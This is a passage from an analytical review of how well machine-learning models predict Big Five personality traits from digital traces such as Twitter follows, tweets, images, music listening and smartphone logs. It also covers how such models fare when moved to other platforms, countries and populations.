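In *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*, Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020) also ask what should count as the true score, since a model trained on self-reports reproduces their faults, and whether personality causes the differences in people's posts that the model uses. If people swear more because they are young, a model may link swearing with low agreeableness even though low agreeableness isn't the cause. In later work, they provide a framework for detecting models that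 function differently in different subgroups. Such a model might give women lower scores than men with the same level of the trait.

Much of this programme requires new data that include several kinds of measures for the same people. In 2025, *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* still cited Park's study, whose participants wrote their posts between 2009 and 2011, as confirmation that language-based scores can be valid measures of personality.

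## Models trained on other platforms and other traces

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from Facebook users, and most come from myPersonality volunteers. To test the method elsewhere, researchers have recruited new people, collected other traces from them and fitted new models. These models usually work, though on average they are less accurate than predictions from Likes were in 2013. They also fail to predict some personality traits, and which ones depends partly on the kind of data used.

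### Followed accounts on Twitter

The closest counterpart of a Like is a followed account on Twitter (now X), which a user follows to see its posts. Researchers can turn users' lists of followed accounts into the same kind of table of ones and zeros. Costello (2020) did this in *Human and Computerized Personality Inferences From Digital Footprints on Twitter* for 1,277 US users who had answered a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire. Most came from Reddit forums for people who earn small sums online, so the sample differs from the myPersonality volunteers. Costello's team checked every account by hand and excluded one participant who had entered Lady Gaga's account instead of their own.

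Together the participants followed 513,634 accounts, but only about 4% of these had three or more followers among the users in the training data. Costello dropped the other accounts and compared four kinds of model on 1,023 of the users. Two of these models, regression on components and LASSO, resembled the methods of the Facebook studies. Random forests beat the other models on every trait.

Costello then publicly registered one chosen model per trait and tested it on the remaining 254 users. This is stricter than reporting the best of many cross-validated results, since the best result is usually partly due to luck. In this test, r was 0.45 for openness, 0.30 for neuroticism, 0.28 for extraversion, 0.13 for conscientiousness and 0.07 for agreeableness. Costello concludes that followed accounts predict openness and neuroticism as well as Likes do, extraversion slightly less well, and the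 other two traits considerably less well.

The match with Likes on openness is less certain than it looks, because the same model's r was 0.45 on the held-out users but only 0.25 in cross-validation on the 1,023 training users. That gap is larger than chance usually produces, and its cause is unclear. Weighting the two figures by the number of people gives 0.29, well below the 0.43 for Likes. The match on neuroticism is more certain, with an r of 0.34 in cross-validation and 0.30 on the held-out users. Averaged over the five traits, r is about 0.25 by either test, compared with 0.34 for Likes.

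That difference may have little to do with Twitter, because the 2013 model was trained on data from nearly fifty times as many people. But its questionnaire was shorter, which lowered the maximum r it could reach.

Many of the most predictive accounts had an intuitive link to the trait. People high in openness were more likely to follow the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, the Dalai Lama and the craft marketplace Etsy. Extraverts tended to follow mainstream accounts such as the sports network ESPN, while introverts were more likely to follow niche ones, such as a Korean pop group. The individual correlations were weak, with none above 0.17 among the 15 most important accounts for each trait.

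The predicted traits also overlapped, as they did in Park's Facebook data. Predicted conscientiousness correlated 0.13 with self-reported conscientiousness but −0.28 with self-reported openness, so it was more strongly related to openness than to the trait it was meant to predict. When Costello used all the predictions together, those for openness, neuroticism and extraversion each added information about their own trait, but those for agreeableness and conscientiousness did not.

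On Facebook, prediction accuracy rose with the number of Likes a user had. Costello found almost no such effect for the number of accounts a user followed, but the test was very unlikely to detect one because 1,023 of its 1,277 users were people whose scores Costello had used to fit the models. For most traits, predictions for those people were very close to their real scores however many accounts they followed.

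Costello and three co-authors published a journal article on followed accounts in 2021, but it predicts mental health instead of the Big Five.

### Labels inferred from interests

Questionnaires are expensive, so some researchers train their models on inferred scores. In *Inferring Neuroticism of Twitter Users by Utilizing their Following Interests*, Cornelisse and Grasman (2020) inferred labels from interests that earlier research had linked to neuroticism. They labelled users who followed several accounts about coping with stress or about artistic professions as probably neurotic, and users who followed accounts about business, yoga or certain kinds of humour as probably stable.

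One model sorted 6,107 users into the right groups with over 90% accuracy. This is weak evidence about personality, because the labels came from the accounts users followed and the model only had to recover the labelling rules.

The better evidence comes from 98 Dutch users who took a questionnaire. Cornelisse and Grasman fitted new regressions to these users' data, using the groups of accounts that the first model had selected. The strongest regression explained 38% of the variance in neuroticism. But it had 20 predictors, and in a sample of 98, 20 unrelated predictors would explain about 21% by chance. The standard adjustment for this lowers the 38% to 22%. That would still be a strong result, but Cornelisse and Grasman did not test the regressions on anyone else.

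### The words in tweets

Costello also predicted personality from the tweets of 1,101 users, mostly the same people. The models Costello chose used 77 scores from word lists, such as the share of a user's words that were swear words or expressed anxiety. On 219 held-out users, r was 0.24 for conscientiousness, 0.21 for both openness and neuroticism, and 0.09 for both extraversion and agreeableness.

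The average, 0.17, is less than half the 0.38 that Park and colleagues reached with Facebook posts. Costello suggests this is because tweets are shorter and contain more slang, and because people post different things on the two sites. Sample size probably matters too, since Park's model was trained on about 75 times as many people. Costello also chose the word-list models partly because they were easy to interpret, though for most traits some of the rejected models did clearly better on held-out users.

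A Japanese study may explain why Costello's tweet models, which used only the words, predicted extraversion so poorly. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Mori Kazuma and Haruno Masahiko found that word use on Twitter predicted traits related to mental health, such as anxiety. Social traits such as extraversion were easier to predict from activity, including how many tweets and likes a user had.

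### Images on Flickr and Twitter

Samani, Guntuku and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality based on images*, compared the profile pictures, posted images and liked images of 300 paying users of the photo-sharing site Flickr who had completed a personality questionnaire. They collected up to 300 posted images and up to 300 liked images per user. They used image-recognition software to describe the colours, objects and scenes in the pictures, then predicted the users' traits from these descriptions using regression with 10-fold cross-validation.

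Posted images predicted personality best overall, followed by liked images and then profile pictures. Posted images did particularly well for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Liked images predicted neuroticism equally well but were not clearly better for any trait. Profile pictures predicted conscientiousness best, even though each user had only one. Samani and colleagues show the correlations only in charts, which makes the accuracy harder to compare with other studies than the ranking.

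Samani and colleagues used weaker personality scores for their comparison between platforms. It covered 334 people with accounts on both Flickr and Twitter, none of whom took a questionnaire. The researchers estimated these users' traits from their tweets, using a text model that others had trained on the status updates of more than 70,000 people, and treated the estimates as the true scores.

That text model's estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at about r = 0.35 in its original data, so the two shared only about 12% of their variance. An image model could therefore match the estimates well by picking up something else that affects both words and pictures, such as age or hobbies. To check the estimates, Samani and colleagues used them to train image models, then tested those models on the 300 Flickr users with questionnaire scores. The models separated high scorers from low scorers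 about as well as models trained on questionnaires did. This is reassuring, although 300 people is a small sample for training the questionnaire-based models.

Judged against these estimated scores, Flickr images predicted openness and conscientiousness better, and Twitter images predicted extraversion better. The scores came from tweets, which should favour Twitter images, because someone who writes about hiking probably also posts pictures of mountains. This makes Flickr's lead on two traits more convincing. Combining both platforms improved the predictions slightly for every trait except extraversion.

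Samani and colleagues list earlier studies that paired questionnaires with images from other platforms. One covered 113 Instagram users, and another covered 3,162 Weibo users and also used text. A third study combined Instagram and Twitter data from 62 people and found that this reduced the errors for every trait.

### Music listening

Nave and colleagues found that people's ratings of unfamiliar music helped to predict mainly their openness and extraversion. In a second study of 21,929 people, Facebook Likes for musical artists also predicted personality. Both studies measured what people said they enjoyed, which may differ from what they play every day.

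*Just the Way You Are* (2021) analyzed the listening records of 5,808 Spotify users and reports that musical preferences and listening habits predicted the Big Five with "moderate to high accuracy". Such labels are relative to the field, in which Samani and colleagues call an r of 0.35 high. By contrast, an earlier meta-analysis of self-reported tastes found only a small role for personality. Listening records may measure taste better than people's own descriptions do, but a model that combines many features will also usually find a stronger relation than a correlation with one genre at a time.

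Spotify's data may also predict different traits best. According to GDN Online's *Music linked to personality*, Spotify named emotional stability and conscientiousness as the traits most strongly linked to music. In Nave's first study, ratings predicted these two traits no better than age and gender did. The difference may arise because people often return to the songs of their youth, so their listening records reveal their age, and both traits tend to increase with age. To test this, researchers would need to compare the Spotify predictions with predictions from age and gender alone.

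*I guess that's why they call it the blues* (Goyal, Hanji and colleagues, 2025) relates the Big Five traits to the genres and emotions of songs that people play on the music service Last.fm. It examines associations and does not predict the traits of new people.

### Smartphone logs

Phones record behaviour that never reaches a social network. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020), 624 volunteers ran a research app on their own Android phones for 30 days and answered a 300-statement questionnaire. The app logged over 25 million events, including calls, app use, locations, songs and when people unlocked their screens, but not the content of messages or calls.

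Stachl and colleagues reduced the logs to 1,821 measures per person and fitted random forests. They chose each model's settings using only the training data and tested it on people left out, in ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. The median r was 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. For agreeableness it was 0.05, and the model's predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone. The models also failed to predict emotional stability as a whole, though they predicted two parts of it, carefreeness and self-consciousness.

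Stachl and colleagues' abstract gives a median of 0.37 for the broad traits, but that matches the figure for extraversion, the best predicted of the five. The median across all five can't be higher than 0.31, whatever the figure for emotional stability. They also describe their accuracy as similar to the 0.34 found for social media, but they base this on the successful models alone, and prediction failed for 43% of the traits and narrower facets they tried.

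Different phone behaviors predicted different traits. Extraverts made more calls, especially at night. Conscientious people picked up their phones earlier in the day and kept more regular hours. People who scored high on love of order, one part of conscientiousness, tended to unplug their phones at more than 60% charge. People high in openness took more photos and spent less time on sports news, which may partly reflect gender.

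Communication data contributed most to accuracy across all the models, and music data contributed almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the Spotify result, because the phone study had far fewer people, and its data on calls and app use may already have provided the information that music could add.

Marengo, Elhai and Montag (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, pooled 21 phone studies and found a correlation of 0.35 for extraversion and between 0.23 and 0.25 for the other traits. The order of the traits fits Stachl's results, but 0.24 for agreeableness looks high beside Stachl's 0.05.

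The likely reason is how Marengo and colleagues chose the figures. Only four of the studies supplied correlations between model predictions and questionnaire scores. For the other 17, they used the strongest correlation between the trait and any single phone measure as a stand-in for what a full model would achieve. In small samples, this selects correlations that are high by chance. If a study of 100 people logs 20 measures, none of them related to agreeableness, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.2.

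Marengo and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger correlations. These signs remained for agreeableness and neuroticism after they removed outliers. The figure for extraversion is easier to trust, since Stachl and colleagues got nearly the same result from people outside the training data. Studies that used call and text logs reported correlations 0.14 higher for extraversion, but no higher for any other trait.

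### The traces compared

The first row of this table repeats the 2013 results for Likes. The number of people is the number tested, except in the last row.

| Platform and trace | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Likes | over 54,000 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Cross-validation |
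| Twitter, followed accounts | 1,023 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.34 | Cross-validation, used to choose the model |
| Twitter, followed accounts | 254 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Held-out users |
| Twitter, words in tweets | 219 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 | Held-out users |
| Smartphone logs, one study | 624 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.05 | Not significant | Repeated cross-validation |
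| Smartphone logs, 21 studies | 387 per study on average | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Mostly the strongest single correlation |

With about 250 people, each r has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so small differences between the Twitter rows and the others mean little, but the larger ones need an explanation.

### What people can show, and to whom

A trace can reveal a trait only if people have a chance to act on that trait and the platform records what they do. Cornelisse and Grasman point out that people use Facebook mainly to keep in touch with friends, and Twitter to follow their interests. Costello attributes the high accuracy for openness on Twitter to this focus on interests. Phones record every call, which helps to reveal extraversion. Unlike a list of followed accounts, they also record when each event happens, which helps to reveal conscientiousness by showing how regular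 someone's habits are. Samani and colleagues suggest that Flickr images reveal more about conscientiousness than Twitter images because people use Flickr for serious photography.

Agreeableness may be hard to predict because these traces reveal little about how people treat others. Stachl's app counted messages but didn't record whether they were kind. Tweets contain the words, but a word count can't distinguish swearing at someone from swearing in sympathy. In another study by Costello, 298 students rated 100 users from images of their Twitter profiles and judged agreeableness with some accuracy, perhaps because people notice such differences in tone.

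Small samples could also explain why the Twitter and phone studies failed to predict agreeableness. Likes predicted it better, but in a sample of over 54,000 people, which is large enough for a model to learn from very faint signs of the trait. A study of 600 or 1,000 people could miss such signs even if they exist in Twitter and phone data.

The evidence is mixed on whether traces with a larger audience, which people might distort more, predict personality less accurately. Tweets appear in front of a user's followers, while few people look at the list of accounts a user follows, and followed accounts did predict personality better on average (0.25, against 0.17 for tweets). But tweets predicted conscientiousness better, even though people should have more reason to distort evidence about desirable traits, and Costello found no general link between a trait's desirability and the accuracy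 of the predictions. Phone logs, which have no audience, were no more accurate overall than Likes, which people knew others could see.

Costello also tested whether the students judged users more accurately when the users' followers were connected to each other, since a close-knit following might make it harder to keep up a false front. Costello found little or no sign that they did, but suggests that close-knit followings may be a poor measure of the pressure to be honest, and that a better test would ask users how many of their followers they know offline.

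## Moving a trained model from one platform to another

Costello, Stachl and the other researchers who worked outside Facebook needed hundreds of people to fill in questionnaires before they could train a model. A company that wants personality scores for its own users would rather skip that step and apply a model already trained on Facebook. But without questionnaire scores, the company can't tell whether the model's weights still work for its users.

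A model trained on Facebook Likes has weights for particular Facebook pages, so it can't run on another platform until someone matches at least some of those pages to equivalents there. A band or brand usually has an obvious counterpart on Twitter, but pages such as "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" may not.

Setting the pages that have no counterpart to zero distorts the predictions, because the model treats a zero as a page that the user didn't like. Suppose the new platform has an account only for Karaoke Nights. In the miniature example with two components, Cleo's predicted extraversion falls from 40 to 33 and Dev's rises from 22 to 30, although neither of them has changed.

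### Translating Likes into shared categories

In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues (2013) applied models trained on Likes to people's Bing searches. Matching the text of Likes and queries exactly gave an overlap of only 5.3% and would have covered 36% of the searchers, many with only a few matches. The researchers therefore mapped both Likes and queries to 219 topics, such as Arts/Movies and Business/Jobs, from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites sorted by subject.

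Bi and colleagues submitted the title of each liked page to Bing as a query, and a classifier assigned each of the top ten results to up to three topics. They then added up the topics for all of a user's Likes and converted the counts to shares. Someone whose Likes led to 30 results about music and 10 about soccer would get 0.75 for music and 0.25 for soccer. They did the same with search queries, so liking Lady Gaga and searching for her give the same topic shares.

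Researchers trained models to predict gender and age group on two thirds of a sample of 457,000 US myPersonality users and tested them on the remaining third. They then applied the models to 3.3 million Bing users whose Microsoft accounts gave their age and gender. The AUC fell from 0.836 on Facebook to 0.803 on Bing for gender, and from 0.771 to 0.735 for age group. Measured against chance (an AUC of 0.5), the models lost 10% of their advantage for gender and 13% for age group.

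Converting Likes into topics may have reduced accuracy more than moving the model to another platform did. In the 2013 Likes study, individual Likes predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.836 here for topics on the same platform. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the gap is only a rough guide.

Translating a user's data into topics could lose more information about personality than about gender. Sports and shopping topics were among the most useful for telling men from women, and the translation easily preserves both. But two musicians with very different audiences can both end up under Arts/Music, and a preference for one over the other may be what reveals openness. Topics do keep some information about personality. In *Personality and Website Choice*, Kosinski, Stillwell and colleagues combined personality scores with the website choices of more than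 160,000 users and found meaningful links between personality and preferred categories of website. Bi and colleagues left personality for future work, so the small losses they reported apply only to age and gender.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Even when two platforms share the same inputs, a ported model can fail because an input is much rarer or more common on the new platform. Suppose that half of Facebook users like pages about live music, and that they score 4 points higher for extraversion than other users, on a scale with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between this sign and the trait is

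$$r = \frac{4 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}}{8} = 0.25$$

If only 2% of users on the new platform follow such accounts, the same formula gives 0.07. The 4-point difference still holds, but it helps predict personality for very few people.

An input that becomes more common on the new platform can cause larger errors. Rieman, Jaidka and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation from User-level Facebook Models to County-level Twitter Predictions*, give the example of "rt", short for retweet, one of the most frequent words on Twitter but rare on Facebook. Suppose a model trained on Facebook subtracts 10 points for every 1% of someone's words that are "rt". On Facebook, where the share might never exceed 0.1%, this changes a prediction by at most one point. A Twitter user with a share of 3% would lose 30 points, outweighing everything else in the model.

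A word can also mean something different on the new platform. Rieman and colleagues suggest that people who are open to experience may use the word "jazz" more, but that in Salt Lake City it can refer to a basketball team. Suppose that people who mention jazz on Facebook score 4 points above average for openness. Suppose also that on another platform, 70% of those who mention it mean the team and score 2 points below average, while the other 30% still score 4 points above. The group as a whole then scores 0.2 points below average (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2), but a model trained on Facebook still adds 4 points to each person's predicted openness.

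Bi and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their Likes model to estimate how liberal or conservative each US state was. The estimates correlated 0.72 with Gallup polls, but the estimate for Oregon was badly wrong. One reason was that many people there were searching for "civil war", the name of a local college football rivalry.

Finally, users of different platforms may have different traits. PsyPost's *Twitter users are higher in openness and Machiavellianism than Facebook users* (2019) describes a study that compared Twitter users with people who use only Facebook. In *Do we behave differently on Twitter and Facebook*, which used the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, the same five types were the most common on Facebook and Twitter, but a forum devoted to personality had a different mix.

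A regression model's predictions stay close to the average of the people it was trained on. With an r of 0.40, they move on average only 16% (0.40 squared) of the way from that average to a person's actual score. If openness averages 35 on Facebook and 38 on the new platform, the average prediction rises by only about 0.5, so predictions on the new platform are about 2.5 points too low on average. This error leaves r unchanged, but a narrower range of scores lowers it. If the standard deviation of openness on the new platform is 70% of its value on Facebook, and openness affects behaviour in the same way, r falls from 0.40 to 0.29.

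Bi and colleagues could correct their gender predictions for the different mix of users because they knew that women made up 63% of their Facebook sample and 47% of their Bing sample. Suppose someone's interests are twice as common among women as among men. The odds that this person is a woman are then 2 × 63/37 on Facebook, a probability of 77%, but 2 × 47/53 on Bing, a probability of 64%. The correction assumes that women have the same interests on both platforms, and that men do too. It also requires the true mix of users on the new platform, which for personality is usually unknown until those users complete a questionnaire.

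### Combining data from several platforms

Most direct tests of personality models across platforms use text. Every platform has words, so a model trained on Facebook posts can score tweets directly. The results apply to Likes only by analogy. A Likes model can have the same mismatches, but it would also lose some information when pages are converted to topics.

Farnadi and colleagues studied how much accuracy falls when a model moves between platforms, using data on 3,731 myPersonality users, 404 video bloggers on YouTube and 44 English-speaking Twitter users. The YouTube scores came from paid raters rather than self-reports. The raters watched one minute of each video and filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the person in it.

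The three datasets had 166 measures in common, mostly counts of different kinds of words. Only 15 correlations between a measure and a trait were significant in every dataset that recorded the measure, and some of these changed direction between datasets. People who used more words scored higher for agreeableness on Facebook (correlation 0.02) and Twitter (0.31), but lower on YouTube (−0.11). People who used more words about motion scored lower for openness on Facebook and Twitter, but higher on YouTube. After a stricter correction for the number of tests, no correlation was significant in all three datasets.

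The Twitter and YouTube results are weaker evidence against moving a model between platforms than they look. The Twitter sample had only 44 people, so a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be significant, and most correlations in this field are smaller. Farnadi and colleagues tested roughly 800 correlations on the Twitter data and found 51 significant, when chance alone would produce about 40. The YouTube results come from a larger sample, but their different direction may reflect how viewers judge strangers rather than how people behave on YouTube.

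Farnadi and colleagues then tested whether adding people from another platform to the training data improved predictions. They measured explained variance, the percentage by which a model's squared error is lower than that of guessing the average score for everyone. It is negative when the model does worse than that guess. The values are averages over the five traits.

| Tested on | Trained on the same platform only | Facebook users added | YouTube users added | Twitter users added |
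|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3.4% | – | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| YouTube | 16.9% | 14.3% | – | 17.0% |
| Twitter | 11.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% | – |

Adding 44 Twitter users to more than 3,000 Facebook users could hardly have made a difference. Adding the Facebook users to the Twitter data could have helped much more, because the Twitter model had been trained on only about 40 people, but on average its predictions got slightly worse. An earlier study led by Farnadi found that extra data from another source did help. Farnadi and colleagues conclude that success depends on how similar the two sources are, including in how researchers obtained the personality scores.

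None of these experiments tested a model on a platform it hadn't been trained on, because the training data always included people from the platform used for testing. Farnadi and colleagues used decision trees. If trained on both platforms, a decision tree can separate Twitter users from Facebook users by a measure that differs between them, such as how much they write, and then give the Twitter users predictions suited to Twitter, which a model trained only on Facebook can't do.

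In their data, emotional stability averaged 0.57 on Facebook and 0.73 on Twitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation on Twitter was 0.20. Guessing the Facebook average for every Twitter user would give a squared error about two thirds larger than guessing the Twitter average, which corresponds to an explained variance of about −67%. Some of the difference between the averages may come from the use of different questionnaires.

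### The same people on Facebook and Twitter

Platforms can differ because they attract different people or because people behave differently on them. Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018), in *Facebook versus Twitter*, separated these explanations by studying the same users on both sites. These users were more likely to write about their families, personal concerns and emotions on Facebook, and about their needs, drives and ambitions on Twitter.

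The same person can write about different things on Facebook and Twitter, which changes the model's inputs. If words about personal worries raise the neuroticism score in a model trained on Facebook, someone who shares their worries on Facebook but not on Twitter will get a lower score from their tweets than from their Facebook posts.

Jaidka and colleagues also found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy more accurately than models trained on tweets, partly because people had written more on Facebook. With equal amounts of text, the models were equally accurate. This suggests that retraining can work well on either platform, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one would work on the other's text, because two equally accurate models can rely on quite different words. The study didn't predict the Big Five.

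### A Facebook model tested on tweets

In *TwitPersonality*, Carducci, Rizzo and colleagues (2018) trained models only on Facebook and tested them only on Twitter. The training data were 9,913 status updates by 250 myPersonality users. They represented each word by 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and combined these into 900 numbers for each post. A separate model for each trait then predicted the author's score from each post.

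To test the models, Carducci and colleagues recruited 24 Twitter users, who took a 44-item questionnaire. The researchers scored each person's tweets one by one and averaged the results. The errors were smaller on Twitter than on Facebook for every trait except openness, and the researchers describe the results for those four traits as significantly better.

However, the smaller errors are weak evidence of accuracy, because the Twitter users' personalities varied less. The last two columns use the standard deviations that Carducci and colleagues report.

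| Trait | Squared error, Facebook | Squared error, Twitter | Variance of scores, Twitter | Explained variance, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −15% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 3% |
| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1% |
| Agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 4% |
| Neuroticism | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3% |

Guessing the Twitter group's average for everyone would give a squared error equal to the variance, and the model does no better than this overall. Ignoring the tweets and giving everyone the average Facebook score would have produced errors of 0.37, 0.32, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.28, almost the same as the model's.

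Carducci and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions tend to fall close to the Facebook average, that the 24 people came from the same social and working environment, and that the errors would probably grow in a more varied sample. The model also had little accuracy to lose when it was moved to another platform, since its errors on Facebook were already close to the variance of the Facebook users' scores.

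Squared error doesn't show whether the model ranked people correctly. Suppose a model's predictions on the new platform correlate with people's actual scores at r = 0.30 but are half a standard deviation too high on average. Its squared error is 1 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.16 times the variance, so the explained variance is −16% even though the model ranks people better than chance. With only 24 people, even a correlation would have had a margin of error of about ±0.4.

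Researchers also study transfer by training a model on one collection of text or speech and testing it on another. An and Levitan did this in 2018 to check the robustness of their neural networks for recognising personality. Novikov and colleagues conclude from their review that text-based models perform substantially worse outside the domain they were trained in, but still better than chance.

The image study by Samani and colleagues indirectly supports the second half of that conclusion. They estimated trait scores by taking a text model trained on status updates and applying it to tweets. Image models trained on those scores then worked on people with questionnaire scores, which would have been very unlikely if the text model had picked up nothing about personality from the tweets.

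### Adjusting the word counts

Domain adaptation means making a model work under new conditions. Rieman and colleagues wanted to use a text model trained on 65,896 Facebook users to estimate the average personality of US counties from more than 150 million tweets. They proposed a method that adjusts the input data without changing the model.

Without adjustment, some counties' scores were more than ten standard deviations from the average. Venango County, Pennsylvania, scored extremely low on openness, apparently because of the lyrics of an Indonesian song. These words had become common in the county's tweets but were so rare in the Facebook data that their weights meant little.

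Rieman and colleagues made two adjustments. For each word, they took the 5% of counties that used it most and replaced their figures with the average for all counties. They also neutralised words whose average frequency differed greatly between Facebook (F) and Twitter (T), using the rule

$$\frac{|F-T|}{F+T} > 0.8$$

Every county gets the Facebook average for any word that is more than nine times as common on one platform as on the other, so these words can no longer affect how the counties rank.

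They checked the results by comparing estimates for whole states with average questionnaire scores from an earlier survey. They also tried two existing methods. CORAL changes the data so that words vary together in the same way on both platforms. Transfer component analysis converts both datasets into new variables with similar distributions, so a new model must be fitted to the converted Facebook data. The correlations with the states' questionnaire scores were as follows.

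| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Rieman and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| CORAL | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
| Transfer component analysis | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The adjustment clearly helped with openness but changed little else. With only about 50 states, a correlation of 0.50 has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so most of the smaller differences could be chance. Transfer component analysis did better for agreeableness and conscientiousness but failed to predict extraversion at all, so it is risky to use without questionnaire scores to check it against.

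Some of the benefit also came from correcting for differences between counties rather than platforms. Rieman and colleagues found that the Facebook-to-Twitter adjustment gave inconsistent results on its own and worked well only after the county adjustment.

These correlations can't be compared with the r of 0.30 or 0.40 for individuals, because errors about individuals largely cancel out in a state's average, as they do in an advertiser's audience. A model could rank the states well by detecting how educated or urban they are, and still be poor at distinguishing the personalities of two neighbours.

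There is some evidence that models can be transferred for individuals, but it concerns stress rather than the Big Five. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media* (2018) used several methods to adapt Facebook models to Twitter. The adapted measures predicted survey-based stress better than age, gender, race, education and income did, for both individual users and counties.

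### Rescaling the predicted scores

Another approach is to correct the scores after the model produces them. Yakut Kılıç and Pan, in *Cross-Domain Error Correction in Personality Prediction* (2016), scored the same people from their writing on Quora, a question-and-answer site, and on Twitter. The distribution of conscientiousness scores was very different on the two sites. Since the people were the same, the difference must come from how they write on each site or from how the model handles that writing.

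Their correction needs only the model's output and a reference set of questionnaire scores, which came from over 20,000 people. Its core is the formula

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{predicted score} - m_p}{s_p} \times s_q + m_q$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation, p stands for the predictions on the new platform and q for the reference questionnaire scores. For example, suppose predictions on Quora average 42 with a standard deviation of 4, while the questionnaire scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 8. Someone with a predicted score of 46 is one standard deviation above the Quora average and gets a corrected score of 38. When a person had scores from several sites, Yakut Kılıç and Pan combined the corrected scores in a weighted average. The method reduced squared error by 23% to 30%, depending on the dataset.

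For a single platform, this formula leaves everyone in the same order, so it can't change r. It corrects scores that are too high, too low or too tightly bunched, but it can't help if the model relies on words whose meaning has changed.

The correction also assumes that people on the new platform have the same average personality as the reference group. If Twitter users really are more open than the reference group, the correction removes that difference along with the error.

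A large reduction in error after rescaling suggests that the original scores were far off, not that the rescaled ones are accurate. Once the predictions have the same average and spread as the real scores, the mean squared error is 2 − 2r times the variance of the real scores, where r is the correlation between the two. At an r of 0.40, the error is 1.2 times the variance, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. Rescaled scores from one platform beat that guess only if r is above 0.50, which few models in this field reach.

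A company can check a transferred model with less data than it would need to train a new one. If 400 of its users fill in a personality questionnaire, it can estimate the correlation between their predicted and questionnaire scores to within about 0.1. The questionnaire scores would also show whether the predictions are too high or too low, and would be a better basis for rescaling them than scores from people outside its user base.

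## Other populations and later years

A company that uses a Likes model on Facebook itself doesn't have to match pages to equivalents elsewhere. But its users may differ from the people the model was trained on, and the model may already be years old.

### The volunteers behind the first models

The 2013 Likes model was trained on data from US users of the myPersonality app. Kosinski and colleagues report that the users' average age was 25.6, with a standard deviation of 10, and that 62% were women. Whatever the shape of the age distribution, at most about one in seven could have been over 50, and the real share was probably much smaller. Of the 9,752 who described their politics as liberal or conservative, 65% were liberal. All the volunteers had chosen to take a personality test and then donate their data, which most users of the app declined to do.

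A model trained on an unbalanced sample, such as one made up mainly of young women, can still work for older men if liking a given page predicts the same traits in both groups, but sometimes it won't. In the 2013 study, for example, liking "I Love Being A Mom" was among the best predictors of low intelligence scores. Participants were about 25 on average, so the women who liked the page had probably had children young, and some of them may have left education early. Most women of 45 are mothers, so at that age liking the page would probably be a much weaker predictor.

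Cross-validation can't detect this problem because the test groups have the same mix of ages as the training data. Suppose that people in their twenties who like a certain page score 4 points below average on a trait, while people over 45 who like it have average scores. If 95% of the page's fans in the training data are in their twenties, the model subtracts about 3.8 points from everyone who likes it. That is nearly right for most fans in the test groups, but in an app for retired people, it would make almost every fan's score about 3.8 points too low.

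### Other countries and languages

Moving a Likes model to another country also removes most of its inputs. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, collected data from Italian Facebook users, who together had liked 434,252 different pages. The 2013 model has weights for 55,814 pages, so it could cover at most 13% of the pages the Italians liked. The pages in common would mostly belong to international stars and brands, and a US fast-food chain may attract different people in Italy than in the United States.

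Text models can transfer between languages more easily. A bilingual word embedding assigns similar numbers to words with similar meanings in two languages, so a model trained on one language can score text in the other. Novikov and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Siddique and Fung that built such an embedding from a separate collection of translated texts. The cross-lingual model did better than a single-language model on three of the five traits. This is encouraging, but the cross-lingual model could still be inaccurate on those traits.

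Researchers more often train a new model in each language. Novikov and colleagues list personality datasets in Dutch, Russian and Spanish, as well as one from a Chinese microblog. They excluded papers not written in English, so their review probably understates how much of this work exists.

### Groups within one country

A model can also work better for some groups than for others in the same country. Novikov and colleagues found few studies that checked for this. In one, Gladstone and colleagues (2019) predicted personality from spending records. Accuracy didn't depend on age, salary or total spending, but the model did poorly for people in highly deprived areas. Perhaps people there spend most of their money on necessities, so their purchases reflect their tastes less. In another, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) predicted the impressions that speakers' voices made on listeners, and found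 that accuracy differed between men and women.

Most studies are too small to show whether a model predicts personality equally well in different groups. With 200 people in each of two groups, the difference between their correlations has a margin of error of about ±0.2. If a model's predictions correlated with personality scores at r = 0.40 for young users and 0.25 for older ones, a study of that size would probably not detect the difference. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about ±0.06.

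### Cambridge Analytica's change of population

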